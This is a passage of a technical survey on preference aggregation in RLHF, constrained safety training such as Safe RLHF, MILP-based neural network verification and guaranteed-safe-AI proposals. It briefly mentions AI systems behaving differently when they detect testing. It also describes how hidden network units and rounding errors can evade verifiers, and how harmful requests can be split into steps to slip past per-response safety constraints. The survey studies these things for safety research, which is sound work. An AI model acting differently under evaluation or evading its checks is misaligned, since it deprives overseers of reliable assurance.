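This has the same form as the best policy under a learned reward, except that the reward is the probability of beating the policy's own responses. Because π appears on both sides of the equation, training has to find it iteratively. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that IPO, a relative of DPO, has the same solution if it trains on comparisons between the model's current responses.

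### How much average welfare these rules can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether these methods at least make users well off on average. They suppose each user gets a utility u(x) between 0 and 1 from each response x, and prefers x to y with probability sigmoid(k(u(x) − u(y))). A larger k means more consistent choices. The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best attainable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

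Some loss is unavoidable. Let k = 10, and suppose that about 20 percent of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. The rest get 0.05 from each ordinary response and nothing from the special one. When the special response is compared with an ordinary one, the first group almost always picks the special response, while the second picks the ordinary one only 62 percent of the time, so the votes split about evenly overall. Votes between two ordinary responses also split evenly. If each user makes one comparison and there are many ordinary responses, no method can tell which response is special. Any method will usually choose an ordinary one, with an average utility of 0.04 instead of the special response's 0.20.

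For k = 10, the paper's bounds are:

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least 5.0 | At least 5.0 |
| Nash learning | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| RLHF or DPO | Above 5.0, at most 25 | Can grow exponentially with k |

Nash learning therefore has the best possible guarantee. On average, its policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility, and the shape of the sigmoid then limits how much lower its own average utility can be. The same argument holds under a KL limit, because the policies it is compared against include the best one within that limit.

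RLHF can do much worse when the compared responses differ from those the model usually gives. Suppose one user in 5,000 gets a utility of 1 from response B and nothing from A or C. Everyone else gets 1 from C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B. B beats C about 2.5 times in 10,000, and A beats C about 2.2 times. If the data hardly ever pair A with B, the fitted reward is therefore higher for B than for A. Suppose also that the reference policy gives A and B equally often and C almost never. A limit of 0.69 nats on the KL divergence from this policy lets the model shift entirely to B but not make C common. Training then moves the model to B, which gives an average utility of 0.0002, although A would have given 0.1.

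Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do this badly when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself. Their bounds describe the worst case and don't measure the loss in deployed systems. Gölz and colleagues also apply their results for the case without a KL limit to Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with a Bradley–Terry fit. The top model there may be less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

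### Strength, membership and interests

Comparisons record which response someone prefers, but not how strongly. When people split evenly between two responses, they may all be indifferent, or they may form two camps that each strongly dislike the other's choice. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, while two per person can reveal the mix of preferences under certain structural assumptions. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. Even with this information, someone has to choose what to maximize. A response that gives everyone a utility of 2 has the same average as one that gives half of them 3 and the other half 1, but a rule that favors equality would select the first.

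All of these rules also depend on who provides the comparisons. In Feng and Pilanci's study, 50 of the 107 participants came from a deep learning class and the rest from the technology industry. A good average outcome can still leave some groups badly off. Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, reply to Gölz and colleagues that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the whole population but not its subgroups. In the five-person color example, two people always get their last choice. Training a separate policy for each combination of overlapping groups could require up to 2ᴷ policies for K groups, or 1,024 for ten groups, with little data for each. Brodkey and Tamez therefore propose guarantees that apply to each group.

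People may also misreport their preferences to get a better result. If the three people who favor blue claimed to rank red last, blue would win with 6 Borda points to green's 5 and red's 4. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyzes rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person drawn at random. In the color example, this gives blue 60 percent of the time and red 40 percent.

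Even honest preferences may not match people's interests. Feng and Pilanci kept answers to the same length in their tests because readers often prefer longer text. If everyone prefers one answer because it is longer, Pareto optimality requires the combined ranking to favor it, even if the extra text helps no one.

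## Treating safety as a constraint on expected harm

A rater who gives a single preference between two responses also has to weigh helpfulness against harm. If someone asks how to launder money, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. Rather than trade one for the other, developers often want the model to be as helpful as it can be without producing seriously harmful output.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmfulness, and label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Crowdworkers agreed 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave one overall preference. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model r. The harmfulness rankings and safety labels train a cost model c, which should give unsafe responses a positive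 cost and safe ones a negative cost.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the requirement as c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response the model might give. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they replaced it with a limit on the average. With the usual KL penalty, the problem is:

maximize E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ τ,

where τ is the highest average cost the developer will accept.

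### Why a limit and not a weight

A simpler method is to maximize r − λc with a fixed weight λ. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights did worse than using the constraint.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give more general reasons to prefer limits for non-negotiable requirements. One is that the right weight may not exist. Suppose a developer can choose among three models:

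| Model | Helpfulness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 0.5 |
| Bold | 10 | 1 |

With a limit of 0.5, the middle model is best, but no weight selects it. A weight below 10 selects the bold model, and a weight above 10 selects the cautious one. A developer who can mix models avoids this problem. Using the bold and cautious models equally often gives a helpfulness of 5 and an average harm of 0.5, and this mixture is optimal for a weight of 10. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a correct weight exists in convex problems.

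Finding a suitable penalty weight can still take many training runs. In an example the researchers replicate from earlier work, it took seven full runs to find a weight that made a network sparse enough, whereas a constrained method can reach the same sparsity in one. They also argue that a limit is easier to hold developers to, because anyone can check whether a model meets a stated limit, and raising the limit visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

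Safe RLHF adjusts λ during training, raising it while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it once the cost is comfortably below. Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this to Alpaca-7B, a small model from early 2023. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. Between rounds, the researchers also attacked the model and added the successful prompts to its training, so the improvement didn't come from the constraint alone.

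### From a search over policies to a search over one number

The constrained problem ranges over every possible policy, but its solution depends on only one unknown. Let λ be a price per unit of cost, charged on any average cost above τ and refunded on any shortfall. The objective becomes

E[r(x,y) − λc(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) + λτ.

The last term doesn't depend on the policy. The rest is the KL-penalized problem from earlier with r − λc as the reward, so the best policy is again an exponential tilt:

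π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( (r(x,y) − λc(x,y)) / β ) / Z_λ(x).

Its value is

g(λ) = β E[log Z_λ(x)] + λτ.

The penalty never lowers the objective for a policy whose average cost is at most τ. So g(λ) is an upper bound on the best value the constrained problem allows, and the lowest g(λ) gives the tightest bound. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find it. The slope of g at λ is τ minus the average cost of π_λ, and this slope never decreases as λ grows. Binary search can therefore find the minimum by raising λ when the average cost of π_λ is above τ and lowering λ when it is below τ.

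The bound is exact under Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have an average harm strictly below τ. Strong duality then holds, so the policy found with the right Lagrange multiplier is the best one that meets the limit. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) had earlier used the same reduction in a two-stage training method.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often. The careful one has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the risky one has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. Let β = 1 and τ = 0.1, so the policy may give the risky response at most 10 percent of the time. With no penalty on cost, it would give that response 88 percent of the time. A penalty of 4 per unit of cost reduces this to 12 percent, and a penalty of 5 reduces it to 4.7 percent. A penalty of about 4.20 brings it to the 10 percent limit.

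Chittepu and colleagues use this to make a finished model safer without retraining it. They sample responses to a small set of prompts, estimate λ, and then use best-of-N sampling with r − λc as the score. They prove that the estimate approaches the correct λ as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. But with rewards and costs between −1 and 1, β = 1, and λ up to 2, the theorem applies only when there are more than six billion responses per prompt. The evidence that the method works with small samples is therefore experimental.

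In those experiments, the estimated penalty on harm for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.6. Lower penalties let expected harm exceed the limit, and higher ones met the limit but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The method gave the best trade-off of any that didn't change the model's weights, though Safe RLHF did better. These results are based on scores from learned reward and cost models. When GPT-4o-mini rated the responses, best-of-N scored about the same at penalties of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. That explanation is plausible, but the safety gain still lacks independent confirmation.

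The theorem also concerns policies that choose among complete responses. Best-of-N approximates the tilted policy, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover methods that apply the score token by token.

### When the policy is a neural network

With or without the constraint, a neural network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to write database queries, bounds the resulting gap between the constrained problem and its dual. The bound depends on how closely the network can approximate any policy, and the gap is zero if the network can represent every policy.

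Training may also fail to settle. Safe RLHF alternates between improving the policy at the current weight on the harm penalty and adjusting that weight, and each change alters the other's target. In a simple example, one player changes x to increase x·y while another changes y to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0, but if both take steps of 0.1 times the slope, they circle it and drift outward, ending up about 64 percent farther away after 100 steps. Standard guarantees for such methods cover only the average over all steps, whereas developers deploy the last model.

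Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, reduce the oscillation by predicting the next update and adjusting the current one for it. To update the weight on the safety constraint (the Lagrange multiplier), their method uses twice the latest gradient minus the previous one. In a toy problem with two responses, the standard method kept oscillating, while theirs converged.

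For unrestricted policies, Li and colleagues prove that the last policy their method produces approaches the optimum at a geometric rate. For neural networks, they prove only that it reaches a neighborhood of the best policy the network can represent. The size of that neighborhood depends on the errors in each update and on the smallest probability the policy gives to any response, which is tiny for long responses. In an experiment with Alpaca-7B, their method met the safety limit, while the standard method became less safe. They chose large step sizes to destabilize the standard method, so the result is better evidence that their method tolerates poor settings than that it outperforms a well-tuned standard run.

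### What an average permits

Even an exact solution can be unacceptable, because the constraint limits only the average harm. Suppose τ = 0.1. The constraint is satisfied both by policy A, which causes harm of 0.1 with every answer, and by policy B, which causes harm of 100 with one answer in a thousand and none with the rest.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
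| Average excess over 0.1 per answer | 0 | 0.0999 |
| Average of the worst 1 percent | 0.1 | 10 |
| Worst answer | 0.1 | 100 |

Over a million answers, policy A might be slightly rude every time, while policy B gives a thousand people instructions for something terrible. If their expected harm is equal and within the limit, both policies satisfy the constraint, and any multiplier λ gives them the same penalty.

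Averaging is correct if the cost scale is accurate, because one answer with a cost of 100 would then be as bad as a thousand with a cost of 0.1, and the policies would be equally harmful. But comparisons can't establish such a scale, because raters would be almost unanimous about which answer is worse whether the cost gap was 10 or 100. A learned cost is therefore likely to understate how much worse a catastrophe is than an ordinary bad answer.

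Negative costs make the problem worse, because very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5, so its average cost meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe. They also trained a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make it safer.

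Their remedy penalizes max(c, 0) for each response, so safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. They prove that as the penalty's weight grows without limit, this becomes equivalent to the requirement Dai and colleagues started from, that every response be safe. At any finite weight, the method still trades harm against reward. In their experiments, the number of unsafe responses fell. But an ordinary language model gives every possible response some probability, so it can't meet the strict requirement if even one possible response is unsafe. A household robot with a list of forbidden states can avoid this problem by never visiting them.

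### Stronger constraints and their guarantees

Training data can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a model against a deliberately pessimistic limit, then test it on held-out prompts. If the test's upper confidence bound on average cost exceeds τ, the algorithm returns no model. They prove that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ, a chosen value such as 10 percent.

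In 30 trials with a small Qwen model and δ = 10 percent, the method never returned an unsafe model. With a Llama model, tested once at each of five thresholds, it met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

The proof assumes that the average cost in the test follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when disasters are rare. Suppose τ = 0.1 and one in 500 of a model's answers has a cost of 100, while the rest have a cost of 0. The model's true average cost is 0.2, so it should fail. But a test of 1,000 answers has a 13.5 percent chance of containing no harmful ones, in which case the model passes, so the error rate already exceeds 10 percent. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that requires only that costs be bounded. But with costs between 0 and 100, even a model that never gives a harmful answer would need about 1.15 million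 test answers to pass. The guarantee also still concerns the average, so it can't distinguish policies A and B.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. One distribution is stochastically smaller than another if its cost is no higher at any quantile, from the best answers to the worst. Developers can also weight the quantiles to get a spectral risk measure. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the worst answers gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the "worst 1 percent" row in the table.

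Full dominance is hard to enforce, so the method adds up the gaps at quantiles where the new policy is less harmful than the reference policy and requires the total to be at least κ. This guarantees that the chosen risk falls by κ only if the new policy is not more harmful at any quantile that counts. Suppose the reference policy's harm is always 0.2, κ is 0.1, and the weights cover the worst 1 percent of outcomes. Policy B causes no harm in nine-tenths of those outcomes, which contributes 0.18 and satisfies the constraint. But its CVaR, the average harm over the worst 1 percent, is 10, fifty times the reference policy's. Chittepu and colleagues report that the gaps where the new policy is worse typically shrink toward zero as training converges, so this may be rare in practice, but the constraint doesn't rule it out.

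In their tests with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cost model rated 97 percent of responses safe after CVaR training, versus 93 percent after Safe RLHF and 55 percent before either kind of training. The CVaR model was less helpful than the Safe RLHF model. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR model less harmful than the Safe RLHF model on 29 percent of prompts, more harmful on 25 percent, and tied on the rest.

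Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, return to a fixed price but apply it only above the limit:

maximize E[r(x,y)] − λ max(E[c(x,y)] − τ, 0).

If rewards lie between 0 and R, breaking the limit gains at most R, so the best policy exceeds it by at most R/λ. With R = 10 and a penalty weight of λ = 1,000, the excess is at most 0.01. (The paper states this bound for rewards between −R and R, but λ then has to be twice as large.) Unlike an ordinary weighted sum, this objective gives no reward for going further below the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism.

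The theorem describes the exact optimum, but in practice Pandit and colleagues use a moderate penalty weight chosen by experiment. They note that their method enforces safety on average rather than for each response, so policy B would incur no penalty. Human judges compared responses from the new method and Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, and preferred the new method's for harmlessness 677 times to 455 and for helpfulness 602 to 503. The new method also used a different cost model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

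### What every version takes as given

All of these guarantees concern the learned cost, which may differ from the actual harm. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. For example, when a reply told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and advised calling a locksmith, the cost model rated it unsafe. The model accepted only 94 of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses as safe, although human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. Pandit and colleagues attribute some errors to training on rankings. Five responses yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push the cost of the least safe of several harmless responses above zero, which marks it as unsafe. Their replacement cost model learns from the labels alone and agreed with people much more often, but 56 of the 898 responses it accepted from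 their own language model were unsafe.

Optimization magnifies such errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gap between optimizing the true reward and a learned one grows exponentially with the size of the reward error and with 1/β. In the constrained problem, the Lagrange multiplier scales any error in the estimated harm. In the two-response example, where the multiplier is 4.2, underestimating a harmful response's harm by 1 makes the response's odds about 67 times what they should be.

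Someone also has to choose the limit τ, and its meaning depends on the cost model. Safe RLHF's labels at least place zero near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The high-confidence, dominance and best-of-N methods train their cost models only on comparisons, which don't change if a constant is added to the cost of every response. Such a constant would be harmless in a reward, but here it leaves the zero point undetermined. People can contest a limit, as Ramirez and colleagues want, only if they know what a cost of zero or −4 means.

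The average harm score also depends on which prompts users send. Suppose 1 percent of training prompts are attacks, each attack produces an answer with a harm score of 10, and all other answers score 0. The average is 0.1. If attacks become 5 percent of prompts after release, the average rises to 0.5, and a user who sends only attacks gets an answer that scores 10 every time. In their work on high-confidence constraints, Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the same prompt distribution in training and use, and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

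Finally, the constraint scores one response at a time. Dai and colleagues note that Safe RLHF covers only single-turn conversations and suggest extending it to longer ones. A cost for the whole conversation could catch a user who asks for a dangerous procedure one harmless-looking step at a time, but not one who spreads the steps over ten conversations. Some harms, such as the effect of a slight political slant in every answer, also grow with the number of users. The constraint misses this growth because the average cost per answer is the same for a thousand such answers as for a billion.

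## Verifying neural networks with mixed-integer programming

A limit on average harm still allows individual responses to be unsafe. Neural network verification sets a stricter requirement that a trained network must meet in every case, and looks for either a proof that it does or a counterexample.

"Misbehave" has no formula, so researchers usually ask the narrower question of whether any input within distance ε of a correctly classified input gets a different class. The distance is usually the largest change to any one number in the input. For a grayscale image with brightness values from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1 at the same time. Ordinary networks often fail this test. A barely noticeable change can make them misclassify an image with high confidence, and researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

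An attack algorithm can search for adversarial examples by repeatedly nudging the image in whichever direction most reduces the correct class's lead. If the search fails, an adversarial example may still exist, and a better attack might find it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that new attacks have often broken defenses that seemed successful at first. They get a definite answer about whether an adversarial example exists by expressing the question as a mixed-integer linear program.

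### Writing a network as linear constraints

Much of a typical network consists of weighted sums, which are already linear. The main exception is the ReLU, a unit that computes y = max(0, x), so it passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose x is known to lie between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Tjeng and colleagues encode the ReLU exactly by adding a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

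y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

y ≤ u·a

If a = 0, the first and last lines force y to be 0, and the second then requires x to be zero or negative. If a = 1, the second and third lines force y to equal x, and the first then requires x to be zero or positive. So a shows whether the unit is on or off, and the four inequalities allow only correct solutions.

The full program includes these constraints for every ReLU, equations for the weighted sums, and bounds that keep each pixel within ε of its original value. It also requires some wrong class to score higher than the right one. This is a constraint satisfaction problem in which any solution is an adversarial example, and a proof that no solution exists is a certificate of robustness. With an objective added, a solver can use the same constraints to find the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image.

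### Relaxation and branch-and-bound

With 100 ReLUs that could each be on or off, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. A solver avoids trying them all by first letting each ReLU's on/off variable *a* take any value from 0 to 1. This relaxation turns the problem into an ordinary linear program.

Relaxation makes the answer less precise. Suppose l = −1, u = 2 and x = 0. The true output is 0, and the exact constraints give y = 0 whether a is 0 or 1. With a fractional a, the upper limits on y are 1 − a and 2a. Both equal 2/3 at a = 1/3, so the relaxed program allows any y from 0 to 2/3. Over the whole range of x, it allows every point in the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the straight line joining its endpoints.

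A small network shows how this affects verification. It has one input, x, which can vary from −1 to 2, and two ReLUs, y = max(0, x) and z = max(0, x − 0.5). The right class's score exceeds the wrong one's by a margin of 0.75 − y + 2z. The network is robust if this margin is positive for every x in this range.

| Method | What it allows | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | y and z take any values in their own ranges, regardless of each other | −1.25 |
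| Linear relaxation | y and z depend on the same x, but each a can be fractional | −0.25 |
| Exact program | Only what the network can really do | 0.25 |

The relaxation allows everything the network can do and some things it can't, so a positive lowest margin would prove robustness. Here the lowest margin is negative, at x = 0.5, where the relaxed program allows y = 1 although the true value is 0.5. Because the network can't produce this apparent counterexample, the result neither proves nor disproves robustness.

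Branch-and-bound resolves such cases by splitting the problem. If the first ReLU is off, then y = 0 and the margin is at least 0.75. If it is on, then y = x and the relaxed margin is at least 0.25. Both margins are positive, so two more linear programs prove the network robust without fixing the state of the second ReLU. In a larger network, the solver keeps splitting the cases it can't settle and drops each branch once its relaxation proves it safe.

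A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify everything that is true. A verifier that uses only the relaxation can be sound but is incomplete. Tjeng and colleagues tested ordinary networks and found that the best incomplete method certified less than half of the perturbation size the networks could withstand.

A complete verifier can take a very long time to answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the verification problem is NP-complete. A network can encode a logic puzzle, which helps explain the difficulty. Each input stands for a statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The requirement "A or B or C" fails exactly when max(0, 1 − A − B − C) equals 1, so one ReLU can check it. Other ReLUs can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Deciding whether any combination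 of inputs passes all the checks is then the same as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, and no known method does that quickly for every puzzle.

### From handwritten digits to larger networks

Other researchers had already used mixed-integer programs for verification. Tjeng and colleagues made this approach much faster, mainly by computing tighter bounds l and u before the search. If a ReLU's input can't change sign within the allowed perturbations, the unit is always on or always off and needs no 0-or-1 variable. Tjeng and colleagues first compute the bounds with interval arithmetic, then use slower linear programs only for the units it leaves undecided.

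The resulting verifier was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex, the leading complete verifier at the time. Its speed depended more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on the size of the network, as these averages for handwritten digits with ε = 0.1 show:

| Network | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained to be easy to certify | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
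| Same design, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, trained to be easy to certify | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| One hidden layer, trained with a different certificate | 500 | 298 | 312 |

For the first network, the verifier reached a definite result on every test image. It certified 95.62 percent of them and found an adversarial example or an existing misclassification for the other 4.38 percent. A strong attack had found failures on only 4.11 percent, while the best earlier certificate could show only that the failure rate was at most 5.82 percent. The attack missed more when larger changes were allowed. For a network tested at ε = 0.4, it found failures on 39 percent of images, but the true rate was 49 percent.

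The largest network had 107,496 ReLUs and classified small color photographs. The verifier could handle a network of that size, running out of time on only 0.31 percent of images. But the network misclassified 73 percent of the images before any perturbation, and the verifier certified about 22 percent.

Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programs for some smaller networks, but mostly relies on branch-and-bound with a relaxation that takes less computation. It passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer instead of solving a linear program for each branch, and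 graphics processors can handle many branches at once this way.

The overall percentage hides large differences. Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and a deliberately simple baseline solved 46 percent of the whole track. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give results for each set of problems. These are some of α,β-CROWN's:

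| Task | Parameters | Inputs to the network | Solved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Photographs, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Photographs, large convolutional network | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

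The last row looks surprisingly good partly because some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The two sets with 200 problems leave out images that a simple relaxation could certify, so the share solved would be higher if those images were included.

Training a network to be certifiable also tends to make it less accurate. One of the new problem sets in 2026 uses state-of-the-art certified networks. One of these networks classifies 84 percent of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN certifies 66 percent of them for changes of up to 2/255 per color value. For changes of up to 8/255, a network with the same design is correct on 57 percent of the photographs and certifiably correct on 35 percent. Across six such networks, 5 percent of 60,000 verification tasks were unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

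### When verifiers disagree

Verifiers in the competition sometimes give opposite answers to the same question, which can't happen if both are sound. In 2025, every problem in one set of 50 had a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN reported a counterexample for all 50, while NeuralSAT reported 12 of the networks as safe and CORA reported 18. Under the main scoring rules, all these answers earned points. When the organizers allowed an error of one millionth in checking the counterexamples, they counted the 30 "safe" verdicts as wrong.

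The photographs with 100 classes produced a similar contradiction. The tool NNV classified 190 of the 200 cases as safe and came first under the main rules, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 29 cases, so at least 19 cases received both answers. With the small tolerance, NNV's score on this set fell to zero. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Part of the difficulty is that the same counterexample can produce different outputs on different hardware, so it may break the rule on one machine and not on another. For 2026, the organizers specified which software would be used to check counterexamples. A counterexample that works only within a small output tolerance now earns points for the tool that found it, but doesn't count against a tool that declared the network safe. The scoring is fairer, but a user still wouldn't know which tool's result to trust.

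Other wrong answers come from ordinary bugs. In 2026, a new tool called Agate gave 955 incorrect or unsupported results after a last-minute programming error. NeuralSAT gave 94 such results, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues set a long-term goal of having verifiers output proofs of their "safe" verdicts. A small independent program could then check each proof, so users wouldn't have to trust a large, complicated verifier.

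### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

A correct proof may not hold for the deployed network, because verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, while deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. For example, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, where the sum rounds back to 16,777,216. The order of operations can also change the result, and that order can depend on the hardware, the software and how many inputs the network processes together.

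Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, show that an attacker can exploit this even without altering the network. They darken an image until Tjeng and colleagues' verifier only just certifies it. They then find the permitted variation that comes closest to being misclassified, and make tiny random adjustments to it until rounding errors change the class. This produces an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out.

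Szász and colleagues consider an attacker who also builds the network. They hide units in it that detect the arithmetic precision or the order of additions and then switch on a completely different behavior. None of the verifiers they tested caught every hidden behavior. The researchers distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as a mathematical function, from practical soundness, which concerns the program that people run.

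For a network from a trusted developer, rounding errors mostly affect inputs near the boundary between two classes, and requiring a safety margin larger than the rounding error would help. A buyer who uses a verifier to screen networks from strangers has more reason to worry. Jia and Rinard suggest networks that use only low-precision whole numbers, which avoid floating-point error. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed order of operations. A certificate would then cover only one setup, and changing the hardware could require a new certificate.

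### What a small region around an input leaves out

The formal question also covers only a small part of what people mean by "safe". A certificate for one image doesn't apply to the next image a camera takes, and it depends on a measure of distance that doesn't match human judgment. People would hardly notice if a white digit moved one pixel to the left, but the move can turn black pixels white, which changes their brightness by 1, so a certificate for ε = 0.1 doesn't cover it. Increasing ε doesn't solve the problem, because at ε = 0.5 any image can become uniformly gray, and no classifier could be robust on images from two different classes. Tjeng and colleagues say that defining the right set of perturbations remains an important research problem. Their verifier can handle other sets if linear inequalities describe them.

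Requirements can be more meaningful when a network has only a few inputs, each with a clear physical meaning. The collision-avoidance networks receive five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft, so a rule can cover ranges of situations instead of small changes to one example. Another set of competition problems requires safety throughout the state space of a simple controlled system with two to six state variables.

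Verification is much harder for language. The sentence-classification problems include users' questions about whether they are talking to a robot, which a chatbot should answer honestly. For each sentence, a language model turns a set of generated rewordings into lists of numbers. The problem is to determine whether a small classifier gives the right label to every point in the smallest box containing those lists. The box may miss a rewording that nobody generated, and it contains points that match no sentence. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has 128 hidden units, and not the language model that supplies its inputs.

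Ladner and colleagues cite 2026 work by Duong, Le and Nguyen toward verifying large GPT models. The small transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters, about 100,000 times fewer than a language model with 8 billion. Even a fast enough verifier would need a formula for what the language model must never write. For an image classifier, the forbidden outcome is that another class gets a higher score. No similar inequality defines "instructions that would help someone build a weapon", and a learned classifier of harmful text would add its own errors to the proof.

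### Guaranteed safe AI

Checking a network alone also can't capture some effects of its outputs. A braking network, for instance, might always give an output in the permitted range and still stop the car too late. Sasaki and colleagues contrast VNN-COMP with ARCH-COMP, a separate competition in which verifiers analyze the behavior of a whole system that a network controls.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending this kind of analysis to advanced AI. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

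Zhang and colleagues' housekeeping robot already has a simple version of all three: a model of the house, a rule against unpermitted changes, and a linear program that finds a plan obeying the rule. The larger proposal would do the same for systems and environments far too complicated to describe by hand, probably with AI helping to write the models and find the proofs.

The main argument for the approach is that tests can cover only some situations, while a powerful system may meet new ones or behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A proof can cover every situation in the world model. To check the proof, people have to understand the world model and the specification, but not how the AI works. This is demanding, but it may be easier than interpreting billions of network weights.

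In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that such proofs can't provide strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof applies to symbols, so its conclusion holds in reality only as far as the symbols describe reality correctly. For many of the most serious threats, Dickson doubts that anyone can build a detailed enough model or collect the data it would need. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one might have to predict its effects on human bodies and on whole populations. Dickson also argues that people would have to keep inspecting a physical device to maintain any guarantee about it, since someone may damage or alter it.

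The proposal already accounts for part of this objection, since it guarantees safety only relative to a world model. The model can also specify a range of possible outcomes instead of an exact prediction, and a proof that covers the whole range holds whichever outcome occurs. This is the same idea as a relaxation and has the same drawback. A wider range is more likely to include the true outcome, but the verifier may then be unable to certify any useful action.

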